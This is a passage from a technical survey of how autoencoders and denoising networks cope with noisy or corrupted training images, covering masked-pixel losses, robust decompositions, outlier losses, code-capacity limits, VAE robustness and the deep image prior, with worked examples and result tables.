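To keep the network from seeing the pixels it must predict, Batson and Royer divide the pixels into 25 random groups. At each training step they replace one group with random values and compute the loss on that group only. In Noise2Void, Krull and colleagues instead replace a pixel with a random one from the surrounding window, which can be the pixel itself. Batson and Royer calculate that with a 5 by 5 window, the best possible network would therefore include 4% of the noisy pixel's value in its output. The method still performs well,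 and choosing the replacement only from the neighbours prevents this.

The same U-Net was trained with three kinds of target, using images with strong synthetic noise independent between pixels. The table shows how closely each version's output matched the clean test images, in decibels.

| Target | Chinese characters | Photographs | Microscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the noisy input itself) | 6.5 | 9.4 | 15.1 |
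| The same noisy image, own pixel excluded | 13.8 | 18.6 | 32.8 |
| A second noisy copy | 13.3 | 17.8 | 34.4 |
| The clean image | 13.1 | 21.1 | 34.5 |

The network trained without clean data matched the others on characters, but on photographs its squared error was about 1.8 times that of the network trained with clean targets. After training, giving the network the complete noisy image worked about 0.5 dB better than still hiding pixels, which suggests that hiding them matters mainly during training. *Noise2Same* (2020) likewise argues that it is not optimal to hide pixels strictly, and uses a different loss instead.

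Unlike the ordinary loss on noisy images, the self-excluding loss can also be used to choose the size of a code. To study gene activity in 2,730 bone marrow cells, Batson and Royer randomly split each cell's molecules into two halves and used principal components to predict one half from the other. The loss was lowest with 17 components. With too few, the stem cells appeared to express genes of other cell types, and with too many, noise still hid the stem cells' marker gene.

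Correlated noise undermines the method. If a pixel and its neighbour have identical noise, the network can estimate the neighbour's clean value from the rest of the image, subtract it from the neighbour's noisy value to get the noise, and add that noise to its prediction for the first pixel. This lowers the loss because the target contains the same noise. Phone cameras produce correlated noise because they fill in missing colours at each pixel from nearby ones.

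Park, Oh and Cho (2026) therefore exclude a whole diamond of pixels around each target in *TM-BSN*. They trained on 320 noisy phone photographs with diamonds of different sizes. An offset of 5 pixels worked best, because the network copied its noisy input at 4 and lost useful information at 6 or 7. They then trained a small U-Net, which can use every pixel, on predictions made with several diamond sizes. It reached 38.08 dB on one benchmark, compared with 39.93 dB for the strongest network trained with clean targets and 37.73 dB for an older one.

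Other methods subsample the image so that the remaining pixels are far enough apart to have independent noise. *Next-Scale Prediction* (2025) points out that this also disrupts the correlations between image pixels and can lose detail. Building two copies from neighbouring pixels has a similar weakness, because neighbours differ in textured regions and may share correlated noise (*LoTA-N2N*, 2026).

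When the noise is independent, the training loss cannot stay below the noise variance, so a loss that does means the network is predicting noise. A loss above the variance does not rule this out, because errors in predicting the underlying image may hide the reduction in loss from predicting noise. The variance can be measured from the difference between two frames of a still scene.

The other weak point is pixels that cannot be predicted from their surroundings. Suppose 1% of the pixels in a black sky are stars, each a single pixel with value 1. The surrounding pixels give no information about where the stars are, so the best prediction is 0.01 everywhere and the stars vanish. A denoiser trained with clean targets would keep any star with a reading above 0.6, because the uniform noise in the worked example cannot reach that value on its own. Subtracting the output from the input can reveal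 this failure, since the difference should look like structureless noise, without stars, lines or texture.

### Separating gross errors from the picture

Scratches, dead pixels and salt-and-pepper noise change a few pixels by a lot. An autoencoder can learn from such images if a separate table S absorbs the errors. Karkare and colleagues write the corrupted images as X = L + S, where L is the part the autoencoder reproduces and S is zero at most pixels. Robust principal component analysis does the same with a linear L. Their training minimises

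‖(X − S) − h(X)‖ + λ × sum of the absolute values in S.

Moving an error into S removes it from the target, but λ puts a price on each entry, so this pays only for large errors. Training alternates between the network and the table:

1. Set S to zero.
2. Train the autoencoder with X as input and X − S as target.
3. Compute what the network failed to reproduce, X − h(X).
4. Move every entry of this difference towards zero by a threshold that depends on λ, and set entries smaller than the threshold to zero. The result is the new S.
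5. Return to step 2 until S and the output stop changing.

Suppose one pixel in the worked example has an error of 3, the network reproduces 0.3 of that 3, and the threshold is 0.8. S then holds 3 − 0.3 − 0.8 = 1.9, which leaves 1.1 of the error in the next target. The uniform noise never exceeds 0.6, so hardly any of it enters S, and only a small code can remove it.

The method therefore needs a network that cannot reproduce the errors. A network with a code of 100 numbers could copy X exactly in step 2, and S would then stay empty. Karkare and colleagues used hidden layers of only 200 and 50 units.

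When the positions of missing blocks are known, one can fill the holes in the input with the mean value and multiply the error at each pixel by 1 if the pixel is present and by 0 if it is missing. Reproducing the filler then does not lower the loss. This method assumes that a network that does well on the visible pixels also does well on the missing ones, which is more plausible if the holes are in different places in different images.

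They tested this method on the same damaged CIFAR-10 photographs used for the VAE. The table compares the method's root mean squared errors with those of the plain autoencoder and an older robust autoencoder. The older robust autoencoder takes X − S as input instead of X, so it needs retraining for every new batch of images.

| Noisy pixels | Missing block | Plain autoencoder | Older robust autoencoder | New method |
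|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 by 10 | 0.030 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| 70 | 5 by 5 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| 70 | 10 by 10 | 0.057 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| 70 | 20 by 20 | 0.239 | 0.195 | 0.144 |
| 350 | 10 by 10 | 0.279 | 0.157 | 0.137 |

The new method had the lowest error in every row, but Karkare and colleagues chose the λ that gave the smallest error. Someone without clean images cannot do that, so the method's advantage is probably smaller in practice.

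*Deeply Learned Robust Matrix Completion for Large-scale Low-rank Data Recovery* (2025) uses a linear relative of the method to recover tables of data with 10% gross errors and Gaussian noise. Including noise in the training helped consistently when every entry was present, but made almost no difference when only 10% of the entries were present, because the missing entries dominated the error.

The decomposition fails when the same damage recurs across images. Dust on a lens, for example, puts the same spot in every image, and an autoencoder can reproduce a constant spot without using any of its code. If a visible defect is absent from S, the network has learned to reproduce it. If S contains the outlines of objects, λ or the code is too small, and S is absorbing part of the underlying image.

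### Losses that discount outliers

Squared error weights large errors heavily. If a pixel's true value is 0.2 and three of its ten copies read 1, their mean is 0.44 but their median is still 0.2. Using absolute instead of squared error trains the network to predict the median. *Noise2Noise* used absolute error to remove random text from photographs, with differently placed text in the input and the target.

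The median fails once more than half of the target pixels are wrong. For pixels replaced by random colours, *Noise2Noise* therefore used a loss that favours the most common value, and the network's output showed little bias even when 90% of the pixels were replaced.

Changing the loss alone does not prevent copying, because a perfect copy of the target has zero error under all of these losses. With only one copy of each image, changing the loss works if outliers are rare and the network cannot fit them as well as everything else. *Robust Variational Autoencoder* (Akrami, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) applies this to whole images that do not belong in the training set. In the Gaussian case with pixel variance 1, it replaces the VAE's squared error e with a term proportional to −exp(−βe/2), so an image's influence on training is proportional to exp(−βe/2). With β = 0.01, an image with an error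 of 20 keeps 90% of its influence, and one with an error of 1,000 keeps less than 1%.

In one experiment, 10% of the MNIST digits were replaced with images of pure noise, and VAEs with a code of two numbers were trained on the result, using a version of the loss for black-and-white pixels. The ordinary VAE reproduced the noise images, while the robust one turned them into images that resembled digits. The outputs were compared by eye, and no error was measured. In related tests, a β that was too small gave the same result as an ordinary VAE, and one too large made the network reject some normal images.

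Lai, Zou and Lerman (2022), in *Robust Vector Quantized-Variational Autoencoder*, found that even a few outliers in the training data can spoil the images an autoencoder generates. They trained a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder whose codes come from a learned list, on photographs of faces, 5% of which wore masks. Of ten faces it then generated, most wore masks. Their method uses absolute errors and adds a second list of codes for likely outliers. After each pass through the data, it assigns the 20% of images with the largest errors to the second list, and it generates images from the main list only. They designed it for data with at most 30% outliers.

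Training can also discount only parts of an example. *RoseCDL* (2025), a method that learns recurring patterns in long signals such as heart recordings, excludes from the loss the stretches it reconstructs worst. It can set the cut-off at the mean error plus two or three standard deviations.

All these losses treat large errors as signs of corruption. Rare but valid images also have large errors, so it helps to look through the examples that the loss discounts most. A histogram of the errors per image can show whether there are outliers for the loss to discount. If every image has similar noise, the errors form a single peak without outliers, and the loss will not remove the noise.

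## Limiting what the code can carry

Noise that is missing from an autoencoder's code cannot appear in its output. This is true whatever the loss, even one that rewards copying a noisy image, because the decoder receives nothing except the code. Information theory gives an upper limit. If the noise is Gaussian and independent between pixels, and the code holds R bits per pixel, no decoder can recover more than the share

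1 − 2^(−2R)

of the noise variance. Half a bit per pixel allows at most 50%, and only if the code holds noise and nothing else. Two bits allow 94%.

In practice, most of the code describes the picture, because a few numbers can describe structure that many pixels share, whereas each pixel's noise needs its own number. Faint texture also takes many numbers to describe, so a code too small for the noise is often too small for the texture, and that detail is lost.

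Limiting the number of entries in a code does not limit how much information it can hold, because a single real number can have any number of digits. For example, the pixel values 0.37 and 0.82 can be stored together as 0.3782, and a decoder can recover both by separating the digits. Trained networks are unlikely to learn this encoding, because a tiny change in the number can scramble the pixel values. A small code therefore makes copying the input difficult but not impossible.

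### Code size

A linear autoencoder that compresses D input values into k numbers passes on a share k/D of the noise. The small nonlinear autoencoders in *From Core to Detail* compressed face images of 2,352 values. With codes of 10, 100 and 500 numbers, they passed on 0.45%, 4% and at most 12% of the noise, while the linear rule gives 0.43%, 4.3% and 21%.

These networks did almost equally well with noisy and clean targets. The paper also tested a reversible network whose code is as large as the image. After training, its code entries can be ranked by how much the images vary along each one, and setting all but the top entries to zero gives an autoencoder of any code size. The table shows the average squared error against clean held-out images, in thousandths per value. The noisy input has an error of 2.5.

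| Code size | Noisy target | Clean target | Reversible network, top entries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.96 | 11.95 | 14.66 |
| 20 | 7.98 | 7.98 | 9.40 |
| 50 | 4.76 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
| 100 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.00 |
| 200 | 2.03 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| 500 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 0.99 |

With 100 entries or fewer, the detail that every network lost outweighed the noise it removed.

A simple calculation for linear networks shows why clean targets made so little difference. If the picture has variance λ in some direction and the noise has variance σ², keeping that direction unchanged gives an error of σ² and dropping it gives an error of λ, so keeping it is better when λ is larger than σ². In these face images, 657 principal components have more variance than the noise, so even the largest code, with 500 entries, had no room for directions that contain mostly noise. A network trained on clean targets can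 still learn to shrink the directions it keeps, but this reduces the error in each by only σ⁴/(λ + σ²), which is less than half the noise variance when λ is larger than σ².

A denoising loss is therefore most useful when the code has more entries than the picture has directions stronger than the noise. The number of such directions falls as the noise increases. A code of 500 entries is safe for these faces at a noise standard deviation of 0.05, but at a higher noise level some entries would be spare, and plain training would fill them with noise.

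An engineer can estimate the right code size from noisy images by counting the principal components whose variance is more than twice the noise variance. In the worked example, the ten patterns have variance 1.12 in the noisy images and the other directions have 0.12, so a threshold of 0.24 gives a code size of ten. *From Core to Detail* applied the same threshold to its reversible networks on artificial data with known variances in 32 directions. With at least 10,000 training points, the count was off by about one direction or less on average.

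The reversible network did best at large code sizes, but each training step took 2.5 times as long as without the penalty that makes the ranking possible. One correction step with Tweedie's formula, applied to the density the network had learned, gave a lower error than cutting off entries at any code size. The correction can shrink each direction according to its noise, whereas cutting off entries keeps or drops each direction entirely.

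A small code does not prevent overfitting either. With the same code size and the same clean targets, the paper's larger autoencoders, which had about 13 times as many weights, had errors 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as those of the small ones.

### Discrete and near-binary codes

A vector-quantised autoencoder replaces each vector that the encoder produces with the nearest entry on a learned list. If the list has 1,024 entries, each position in the code holds at most 10 bits. This rounding also removes small shifts. If a vector from a clean image lies exactly on an entry, and noise moves it by less than half the distance to the nearest other entry, the decoder receives the same entry as it would without the noise.

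Larger shifts make a code value round to the wrong entry. For example, the value might be 0 or 1 for clean images, with uniform noise of different strengths added before it is rounded to the nearer of the two.

| Noise range | Squared error without rounding | Squared error with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.4 | 0.053 | 0 |
| ±0.6 | 0.12 | 0.083 |
| ±1.2 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With noise of ±0.6, one value in twelve ends up on the wrong side of the threshold. With ±1.2, 29% do, which gives a mean squared error of 0.29, higher than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. The mistakes also look different from ordinary noise, because the decoder draws a wrong feature at full strength instead of a slightly altered right one.

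Rounding helps only if the clean codes are close to the list entries. The amounts of the ten patterns in the worked example can take any value, so rounding them to multiples of 0.5 removes no noise on average. It adds a rounding error of about 0.5²/12 = 0.02 per pattern, which raises the projection's error from 1.2 to 1.4. Training a network with a list pulls its clean codes towards the entries, but the network loses any differences between images that share the same entries.

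*Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders* (Hanaoka, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) uses noise instead of rounding to get nearly binary codes. Its layer squashes each code entry into the range from 0 to 1, then adds Laplace noise with a spread of 1/ε. The encoder cannot make the noise negligible by sending larger values, so training pushes the entries towards 0 and 1, where the decoder can tell them apart most easily.

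The squashing step makes entries near the ends of the range less sensitive to noise. If input noise changes a value from 6 to 5 before squashing, the result changes only from 0.998 to 0.993. A change of the same size from 0.5 to −0.5 moves the result from 0.62 to 0.38, across the midpoint.

Hanaoka and colleagues prove an upper limit on the bits each entry can carry, and this limit depends only on ε. Their network has 32,768 entries for a 128 by 128 pixel image that takes 131,072 bits to store. Together, the entries can carry at most 6,205 bits for ε = 1 and 64,941 bits for ε = 10. The network is a U-Net, whose direct connections from encoder to decoder would normally let the image bypass the code, so they placed a noisy layer on each of these connections too.

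They tested the network as an anomaly detector on seven sets of medical images, training it only on normal images. In some runs they corrupted the training inputs with smooth random blobs and kept the clean images as targets. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one, averaged over the seven sets. Each limited network in the table uses the ε that gave the best average score.

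| Training input | Unlimited code | Limited code |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.590 | 0.805 (ε = 1) |
| Corrupted with blobs | 0.797 | 0.828 (ε = 10) |

Either measure alone prevented most of the copying, and using both worked best. With an unlimited code and clean inputs, the score fell below 0.5 on one set of brain scans and one set of retina photographs, which means the network reproduced abnormal images at least as well as normal ones.

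When the inputs were corrupted, limiting the code added 0.04 to 0.13 on retina photographs, tissue slides and one of two sets of chest X-rays, where the abnormalities are diffuse or subtle. It made little difference on the other set of chest X-rays and on brain tumours, which resemble the blobs. Hanaoka and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other. Corruption trains the network to remove a particular kind of change, and the limited code restricts changes unlike the corruption.

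The scores are slightly too high because Hanaoka and colleagues chose the settings on the test images. The average varied by at most 0.012 for ε between 3 and 30, so the choice of ε matters little. A more serious limitation for restoration is that they measured detection rather than the noise in the output. The guarantee is also weak at ε = 10, where it allows about 4 bits per pixel. That is enough in principle to carry more than 99% of independent Gaussian noise if the code held nothing else. At ε = 1 it allows 0.38 bits per pixel, enough for at most 41% of the noise.

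### Sparse codes

A sparse code has many entries, but only a few are active for any one image. An entry that is on in half of all images holds at most 1 bit, and one that is on in 5% holds at most 0.29 bits. A sparse code can therefore have more entries than the image has pixels and still hold little information. Unlike a small code, it can also use different entries for different images.

Hanaoka and colleagues encourage sparsity by adding this penalty for each entry:

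ρ ln(ρ/a) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − a)),

where a is the entry's average value over a batch of training images and ρ is the desired average, 0.05 in their experiments. The penalty is zero when a equals ρ. They estimated the information in the codes after rounding every entry to 0 or 1. It was 14,800 bits per image with the penalty and 26,300 without. On brain scans with tumours, the detection score at ε = 30 was almost the same either way, 0.939 with the penalty and 0.942 without.

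A variant of the worked example shows how sparsity can remove noise that a fixed small code cannot. Suppose there are 100 perpendicular patterns instead of ten, and each image contains ten of them chosen at random, in amounts of variance 1. Every direction then has an average variance of 0.1, so principal component analysis gives no basis for dropping any of them. The best linear network multiplies every direction by 0.45 and has an error of 5.5.

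A sparse code could keep only amounts above 1 or below −1 and set the rest to zero. If the noise along each pattern is roughly Gaussian, the error falls to about 3.1. Losing parts of the picture accounts for 2.2 of this, because about two thirds of the patterns present in an image fall below the threshold. A network that could identify the ten patterns present would have an error of 1.07. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 loses less of the picture but lets more noise through, and the error rises to 3.7.

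### A penalty on the encoder's sensitivity

A contractive autoencoder limits how strongly the code reacts to small changes in the input. Its loss is

‖x − g(f(x))‖² + c × sum of (∂f_i/∂x_j)²,

where the sum runs over every code entry i and every pixel j. Each term is the squared change in one code entry per unit of change in one pixel, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

Training can reduce this penalty without changing the network's output. For example, dividing all the weights of a linear encoder by 10 and multiplying the decoder's by 10 cuts the penalty to a hundredth and leaves the output the same. Using the same weights in the encoder and decoder prevents this.

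For a linear network with shared weights, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives a gain of 1 − c/(2λ) in a direction where the training images have variance λ, or 0 if this is negative. Suppose the network trains on the noisy images from the worked example, with each image as its own target.

| Penalty strength c | Gain along the patterns | Gain along the other directions | Error to clean image |
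|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 10.3 |
| 0.24 | 0.89 | 0 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 2.4 |

At a penalty strength of c = 0.24, the network matches the best linear denoiser even though it is trained without clean targets. In this network, the summed squared sensitivities of the code equal S, the sum of the output pixels' sensitivities to their own input pixels. This c is twice the noise variance, which makes the penalty exactly cancel the reward for copying. Choosing c therefore requires knowing the noise variance, and if c is too low, the network copies its input.

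Nonlinear networks have no such exact result. The penalty controls the slope only at the training images, so strong noise can move an input a short distance away to where the network is steep. The evidence for the penalty is also modest. When Li and colleagues tested whether clean and corrupted inputs could be told apart from their codes, corruption was almost as easy to detect with a contractive autoencoder as with a plain one.

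### KL weight and encoder variance

A VAE limits what its code can carry by adding noise to it. The larger the encoder variance, the less precisely the decoder can recover each entry of the code. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021) use this in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* to calculate how large a disturbance a VAE can tolerate.

They start from the output that the decoder produces for the mean code of the undisturbed image, and choose a radius r around it. A VAE is robust to a disturbance if random codes for the disturbed image decode to within r of that output more often than not. The robustness margin is the length below which every possible disturbance passes this test. For small disturbances, Camuto and colleagues prove that

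margin ≥ s × Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖.

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the smallest standard deviation that the encoder gives to any code entry.
- p is the probability that a random code for the undisturbed image decodes to within r.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, for example 0 for 50% and 1.28 for 90%.
- ‖J‖ is the square root of the summed squared sensitivities of the mean code, the same sum that appears in the contractive penalty.

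A larger encoder variance or a less sensitive encoder thus widens the margin. If the variance is too large, p falls below 50% and the guarantee no longer holds, because the VAE's randomness already moves the output too far.

The linear VAE trained on the worked example's noisy images with a decoder variance of 0.12 has s = 0.33 and ‖J‖ = 2.8. With a radius of 1.31, p is 90%, so the guaranteed margin is 0.15. The exact margin is about 0.96, so the guarantee is very cautious here. In Camuto and colleagues' experiments on real images, the guaranteed margins were closer to the measured ones.

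Camuto and colleagues show that when the KL term is multiplied by a weight β, the best encoder distribution is proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to the power 1/β. As β increases above 1, this distribution approaches the prior, so its variance rises and the encoder's sensitivity falls.

In the linear VAE, raising β from 1 to 4 increases the encoder variance from 0.11 to 0.43 and lowers the gain along the patterns from 0.89 to 0.57. The noise in the output falls from 0.96 to 0.39, but the lost part of the picture grows from 0.11 to 1.84, so the total error doubles. A larger β helps if the decoder variance is too small. With a decoder variance of 0.06 and a code of 100 numbers, β = 2 lowers the error from 3.8 to 1.07.

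Camuto and colleagues tested the effect on denoising by adding a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 to the encoder's standard deviation in VAEs trained on handwritten digits. They gave the VAEs digits with Gaussian noise and calculated how probable the clean digit was under the decoder's output. As the noise grew, the clean digit remained more probable in the VAEs with larger constants. This is a net gain on simple black-and-white images, which have little fine detail to lose. They also found that a very large β destroys the reconstructions.

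### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Random noise spreads over all directions of the image, whereas an attacker can put the whole disturbance where the network is most sensitive. In the worked example, both disturbances could have a squared length of 12. Only a tenth of the random noise's squared length lies along the ten patterns, so the noise changes the output of the best linear denoiser by a squared length of 0.96. An attack entirely along the patterns changes it by 9.6. This tenfold difference equals the ratio of pixels to patterns, which would be larger for a large photograph with few important directions.

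Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, searched for small changes to an image that make its code distribution match that of a target image. For an ordinary VAE trained on faces, such a change made the output look much like the person in the target image.

The total correlation measures how far the entries of the code, taken over all images, are from being independent. Penalizing it increases the encoder variance with less loss of detail than a larger KL weight. The penalty made attacks harder, but the outputs still got worse, and in many cases too strong a penalty made attacks easier again.

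To recover the detail, they combined the penalty with a VAE that has several levels of codes. This brought no improvement when the decoder used only the lowest level, probably because an attacker had to change only that level. It worked much better when the decoder used all levels. The table shows how often a classifier correctly identifies a photograph's content from its code.

| Photographs | Model | No attack | Under attack |
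|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Ordinary VAE | 72% | 15% |
| | Total-correlation penalty | 69% | 46% |
| | Penalty and several levels | 78% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary VAE | 57% | 16% |
| | Total-correlation penalty | 49% | 26% |
| | Penalty and several levels | 48% | 39% |

Even with several levels, the two protected models did worse than the ordinary VAE on CIFAR-10 when there was no attack.

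Willetts and colleagues consider it plausible that a model's abilities to remove random noise and resist attacks are linked. Camuto and colleagues' digit experiments support this for encoder variance, since the larger constants also helped against attacks designed to push the output as far as possible from the original.

Training on random noise gave no such protection in experiments by Irobe, Aoki and colleagues (*Robust VAEs via Generating Process of Noise Augmented Data*, 2024). They trained one VAE on clean digits and another on the same digits plus copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05. Under attack, a classifier was not significantly more accurate with the second VAE's codes than with the first's.

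The extra training also moved the codes of noisy images further from those of their clean originals. The average squared distance was 0.89 for the VAE trained on clean digits and 3.24 for the one trained on both clean and noisy digits. The distances varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.29 and 5.12. The average probably rose because the noisy copies were ordinary training images, not corrupted inputs with clean targets, so encoding their noise helped the VAE reconstruct them.

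Irobe and colleagues then changed the prior to cover pairs of codes. It assumes that the codes of a clean image and its noisy copy differ only slightly, and the KL term penalizes the squared distance between the two codes. This reduced the average distance to 0.53 and improved accuracy under strong attacks. It also lowered the reconstruction error on clean digits to 796, on the paper's scale, compared with 862 for the ordinary VAE and 916 when noisy copies were added without changing the prior. The experiments covered only handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing.

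### Noise on the code and noise on the input

Many image generators produce a code and then decode it into an image. The generated code always contains small errors, so some image generators from 2026 use decoders trained on codes with added noise. This helps the decoder tolerate errors in the code, but it does not make the whole autoencoder tolerate noise in an input image. The noise is added after the encoder, so an encoder trained on clean images never receives a noisy one during training.

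Adding noise to the code during training can help only a little, as the worked example shows. An autoencoder with ten code entries, trained on the clean images, has an error of 2.28 on noisy ones if its encoder keeps random weights for the 90 directions that contain no picture. Code noise of variance 0.01 shrinks the decoder's output by 1% and lowers the error only to 2.24. Raising the variance to 0.228, which matches the disturbance that pixel noise causes in each code entry, lowers the error to 1.86. Training on noisy inputs with clean targets removes the random weights and lowers the error to 1.07.

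Strong noise added to the code can still reduce copying by limiting how much information the code carries, as the medical-imaging results with clean training inputs show. At ε = 1, Hanaoka and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to entries that lie between 0 and 1. The noise that makes a decoder tolerant of small errors is usually far weaker than the code, so it leaves most of the code's capacity intact.

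An encoder trained together with its decoder can also reduce the effect of code noise by enlarging its codes. If it multiplies every entry by 10, the variance of fixed-strength code noise relative to the code falls to a hundredth of what it was, while the share of the code that comes from noise in the input image stays the same. The KL term of a VAE discourages this by penalizing large mean codes, and the squashing step in Hanaoka and colleagues' layer prevents it.

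## Architectures and inference that favour clean output

A network's layers and the way it finds a code for an image also affect how much corruption reaches the output, even if training included no corrupted images. Some networks learn smooth structure long before they learn noise. Others can output only images that resemble their training data, but they need a better way to choose the code than the encoder's single estimate.

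### Fitting a convolutional network to one noisy image

*Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) trains a convolutional network, starting from random weights, to turn a fixed input of random numbers into one noisy image, without using any other images. The network has about two million weights, enough to reproduce almost any image, including its noise. But gradient descent fits natural images much faster than noise, so partway through training the output is cleaner than the target.

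"Deep Image Prior" fitted a convolutional network separately to a photograph, the photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The loss fell quickly for the photograph, with or without added noise, and much more slowly for the shuffled pixels and the pure noise. The shuffled version has the same pixel values as the photograph, so the difference in speed must come from their arrangement.

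They also tested the method on nine colour photographs with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 25 on a 0–255 scale. The noisy photographs have a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 20.2 dB relative to the clean ones.

| Method | Match to the clean image |
|---|---|
| Deep image prior, 1,800 steps | 29.22 dB |
| Deep image prior, outputs of the last steps averaged | 30.43 dB |
| Deep image prior, two such runs averaged | 31.00 dB |
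| Non-local means | 30.26 dB |
| CBM3D | 31.42 dB |

Non-local means and CBM3D are older methods that combine similar patches within the image and need no training. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, found that the deep image prior did better than BM3D on their test images, so the ranking depends on the images and settings.

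In the deep image prior, the network's input contains no information about the picture, so the weights have to store all of it. An ordinary autoencoder receives the noisy image as input, and Zhang and colleagues found that convolutional networks easily learn to copy such an input to the output, so a convolutional autoencoder won't necessarily remove noise.

### Why smooth structure comes first

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi trace the effect to the steps that enlarge the image inside the network. These steps usually fill in new pixels by interpolating between old ones, which is a convolution with a fixed smoothing filter. When they replaced the fixed filters with learned ones, the network fitted a clean image only slightly faster than noise, and even this advantage vanished in very large networks.

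They analysed a network with one hidden layer and a fixed filter. The output can be split into waves of different frequencies, and each wave has a weight σ that depends only on the filter. After t steps of gradient descent with step size η, the network has fitted approximately the share

1 − (1 − ησ²)^t

of each wave. For common filters, σ falls quickly from slow waves to fast ones. The energy of natural images is mostly in the slow waves, whereas independent noise is equally strong in all of them. For an image made of the p slowest of n waves, they prove that stopping at the right time leaves an error of at most a constant times p/n of the noise. The projection in the worked example leaves the same kind of share, 10/100.

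In the worked example, suppose the ten patterns are smooth and a linear network fits one noisy image, starting from the average image. Each step closes 10% of the remaining gap between the network's output and the noisy image along the patterns, but only 0.1% of the gap in the other 90 directions.

| Steps | Loss (error to the noisy image) | Error to the clean image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.9 | 1.7 |
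| 20 | 10.5 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 12 |

Here the order of learning comes from the architecture, so it exists even with a single image, whereas in a plain linear autoencoder it comes from the variance of the training data.

Early stopping can't remove smooth noise, because the network fits it as fast as the picture. If noise with a squared length of 12 lies entirely along the smooth patterns, as blotchy noise nearly does, the error after 20 steps is 9.4. A black block is also mostly smooth apart from its edges, so the network should reproduce it early. Early stopping does remove fine texture, because the network fits it as slowly as rough noise.

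Compression artifacts are an intermediate case. When Ulyanov and colleagues restored a heavily compressed picture, the network's output after 2,400 steps showed most of the picture without the halos and blocky edges. By 50,000 steps the network had reproduced the artifacts too.

### Choosing when to stop

Ulyanov and colleagues used a fixed number of steps for all nine photographs, which works if the images resemble one another and have similar noise. Kim, Lee and Shin (2022) propose a more general rule in *Zero-shot Blind Image Denoising via Implicit Neural Representations*. They estimate the noise level from the image itself and stop when the error between the output and the noisy image falls below that level, because an output identical to the clean image would differ from the noisy image by exactly the noise.

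In the worked example, the rule stops training at step 10, when the loss falls below 12, and the error to the clean image is 1.7. This is a little early, because even the best output contains the noise along the ten patterns and so has a loss of about 10.5. Overestimating the noise variance does more harm here than underestimating it. With an estimate of 0.14 instead of 0.12, training stops at step 6 with an error of 3.1. With 0.10, it stops at step 39 with an error of 1.18.

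Another option is to change the training so that it doesn't need early stopping. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (2019) uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each weight update. With this method, the error relative to the noisy image settled at roughly the noise level, whereas ordinary gradient descent drove it to zero.

### Networks that map coordinates to colours

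The network in Kim and colleagues' method is fully connected rather than convolutional. It takes the position of one pixel as input and outputs that pixel's colour. Training it on all the pixels of one noisy image stores the image in the weights. In their example, the output was closest to the clean image after about 300 training steps and then became noisier.

They found that layers near the output produce most of the fine detail, including the noise, while the early layers barely change after the best stopping point. They therefore apply weight decay only to the last two layers. The table compares the result with the deep image prior and with Self2Self, which hides random pixels of a single image and learns to predict them. The photographs in the left column had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most 25, and the other images had real noise.

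| Method | Nine photographs | Microscopy, single exposure | Microscopy, 16 exposures averaged | Photographs with camera noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep image prior | 33.0 dB | 31.20 dB | 39.34 dB | 36.95 dB |
| Self2Self | 34.0 dB | 30.71 dB | 36.00 dB | 37.52 dB |
| Coordinate network | 34.9 dB | 34.01 dB | 41.56 dB | 37.71 dB |

The method's lead on photographs with camera noise is small. Kim and colleagues chose weak and real noise because they expected methods that hide pixels to blur too much there, so the results provide little evidence about strong noise. Like the deep image prior, the method has to train a new network for every image, which rules it out for many uses.

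### Searching for the code

A decoder trained on clean images can serve as a filter even though its encoder's guess is unreliable for corrupted ones. One can keep the decoder g fixed and look for the code z that minimises

‖y − g(z)‖² / (2v) + ‖z‖² / 2,

where y is the corrupted image and v the variance of its noise. The left term makes the decoded image match the input, and the right term keeps the code plausible under the VAE's prior. Gradient descent changes the code in small steps, while all the weights stay the same.

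Noise that the decoder cannot produce has no effect on the result. In the worked example, changing the code moves the output only along the ten patterns, so noise in the other 90 directions adds only a constant to the left term and does not change its slope. For a curved decoder, the same holds near the solution for noise perpendicular to the surface of possible outputs.

The table shows the error relative to the clean image for a search with step size 0.05. The search starts either from an all-zero code or from the guess of an encoder that still has random weights for the 90 unused directions.

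| Steps | Start from zero | Start from the encoder's guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.28 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 1.07 |

Both searches approach 1.07, the lowest error possible for a linear method. The encoder's guess saves steps but does not affect the final answer.

The search works only if the decoder cannot draw the corruption. With 100 code entries and a decoder that draws all directions equally easily, 89% of the noise in the 90 directions would get through, and the error would be 9.7. A more thorough search would then copy the noisy input more accurately. If a black block is not marked as missing, the search will also look for a code that draws it.

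Penninga and van Sloun (2026), in *Iterative Amortized Hierarchical VAE*, sped up the search for VAEs with many levels of codes. Changing one code in such a VAE normally requires recomputing every later level, so the computation grows with the square of the number of levels. Their decoder's output is a sum of frequency bands, each computed from its own codes, so changing one code affects only one band. In deep networks, this made the search 35 times faster than in the usual design.

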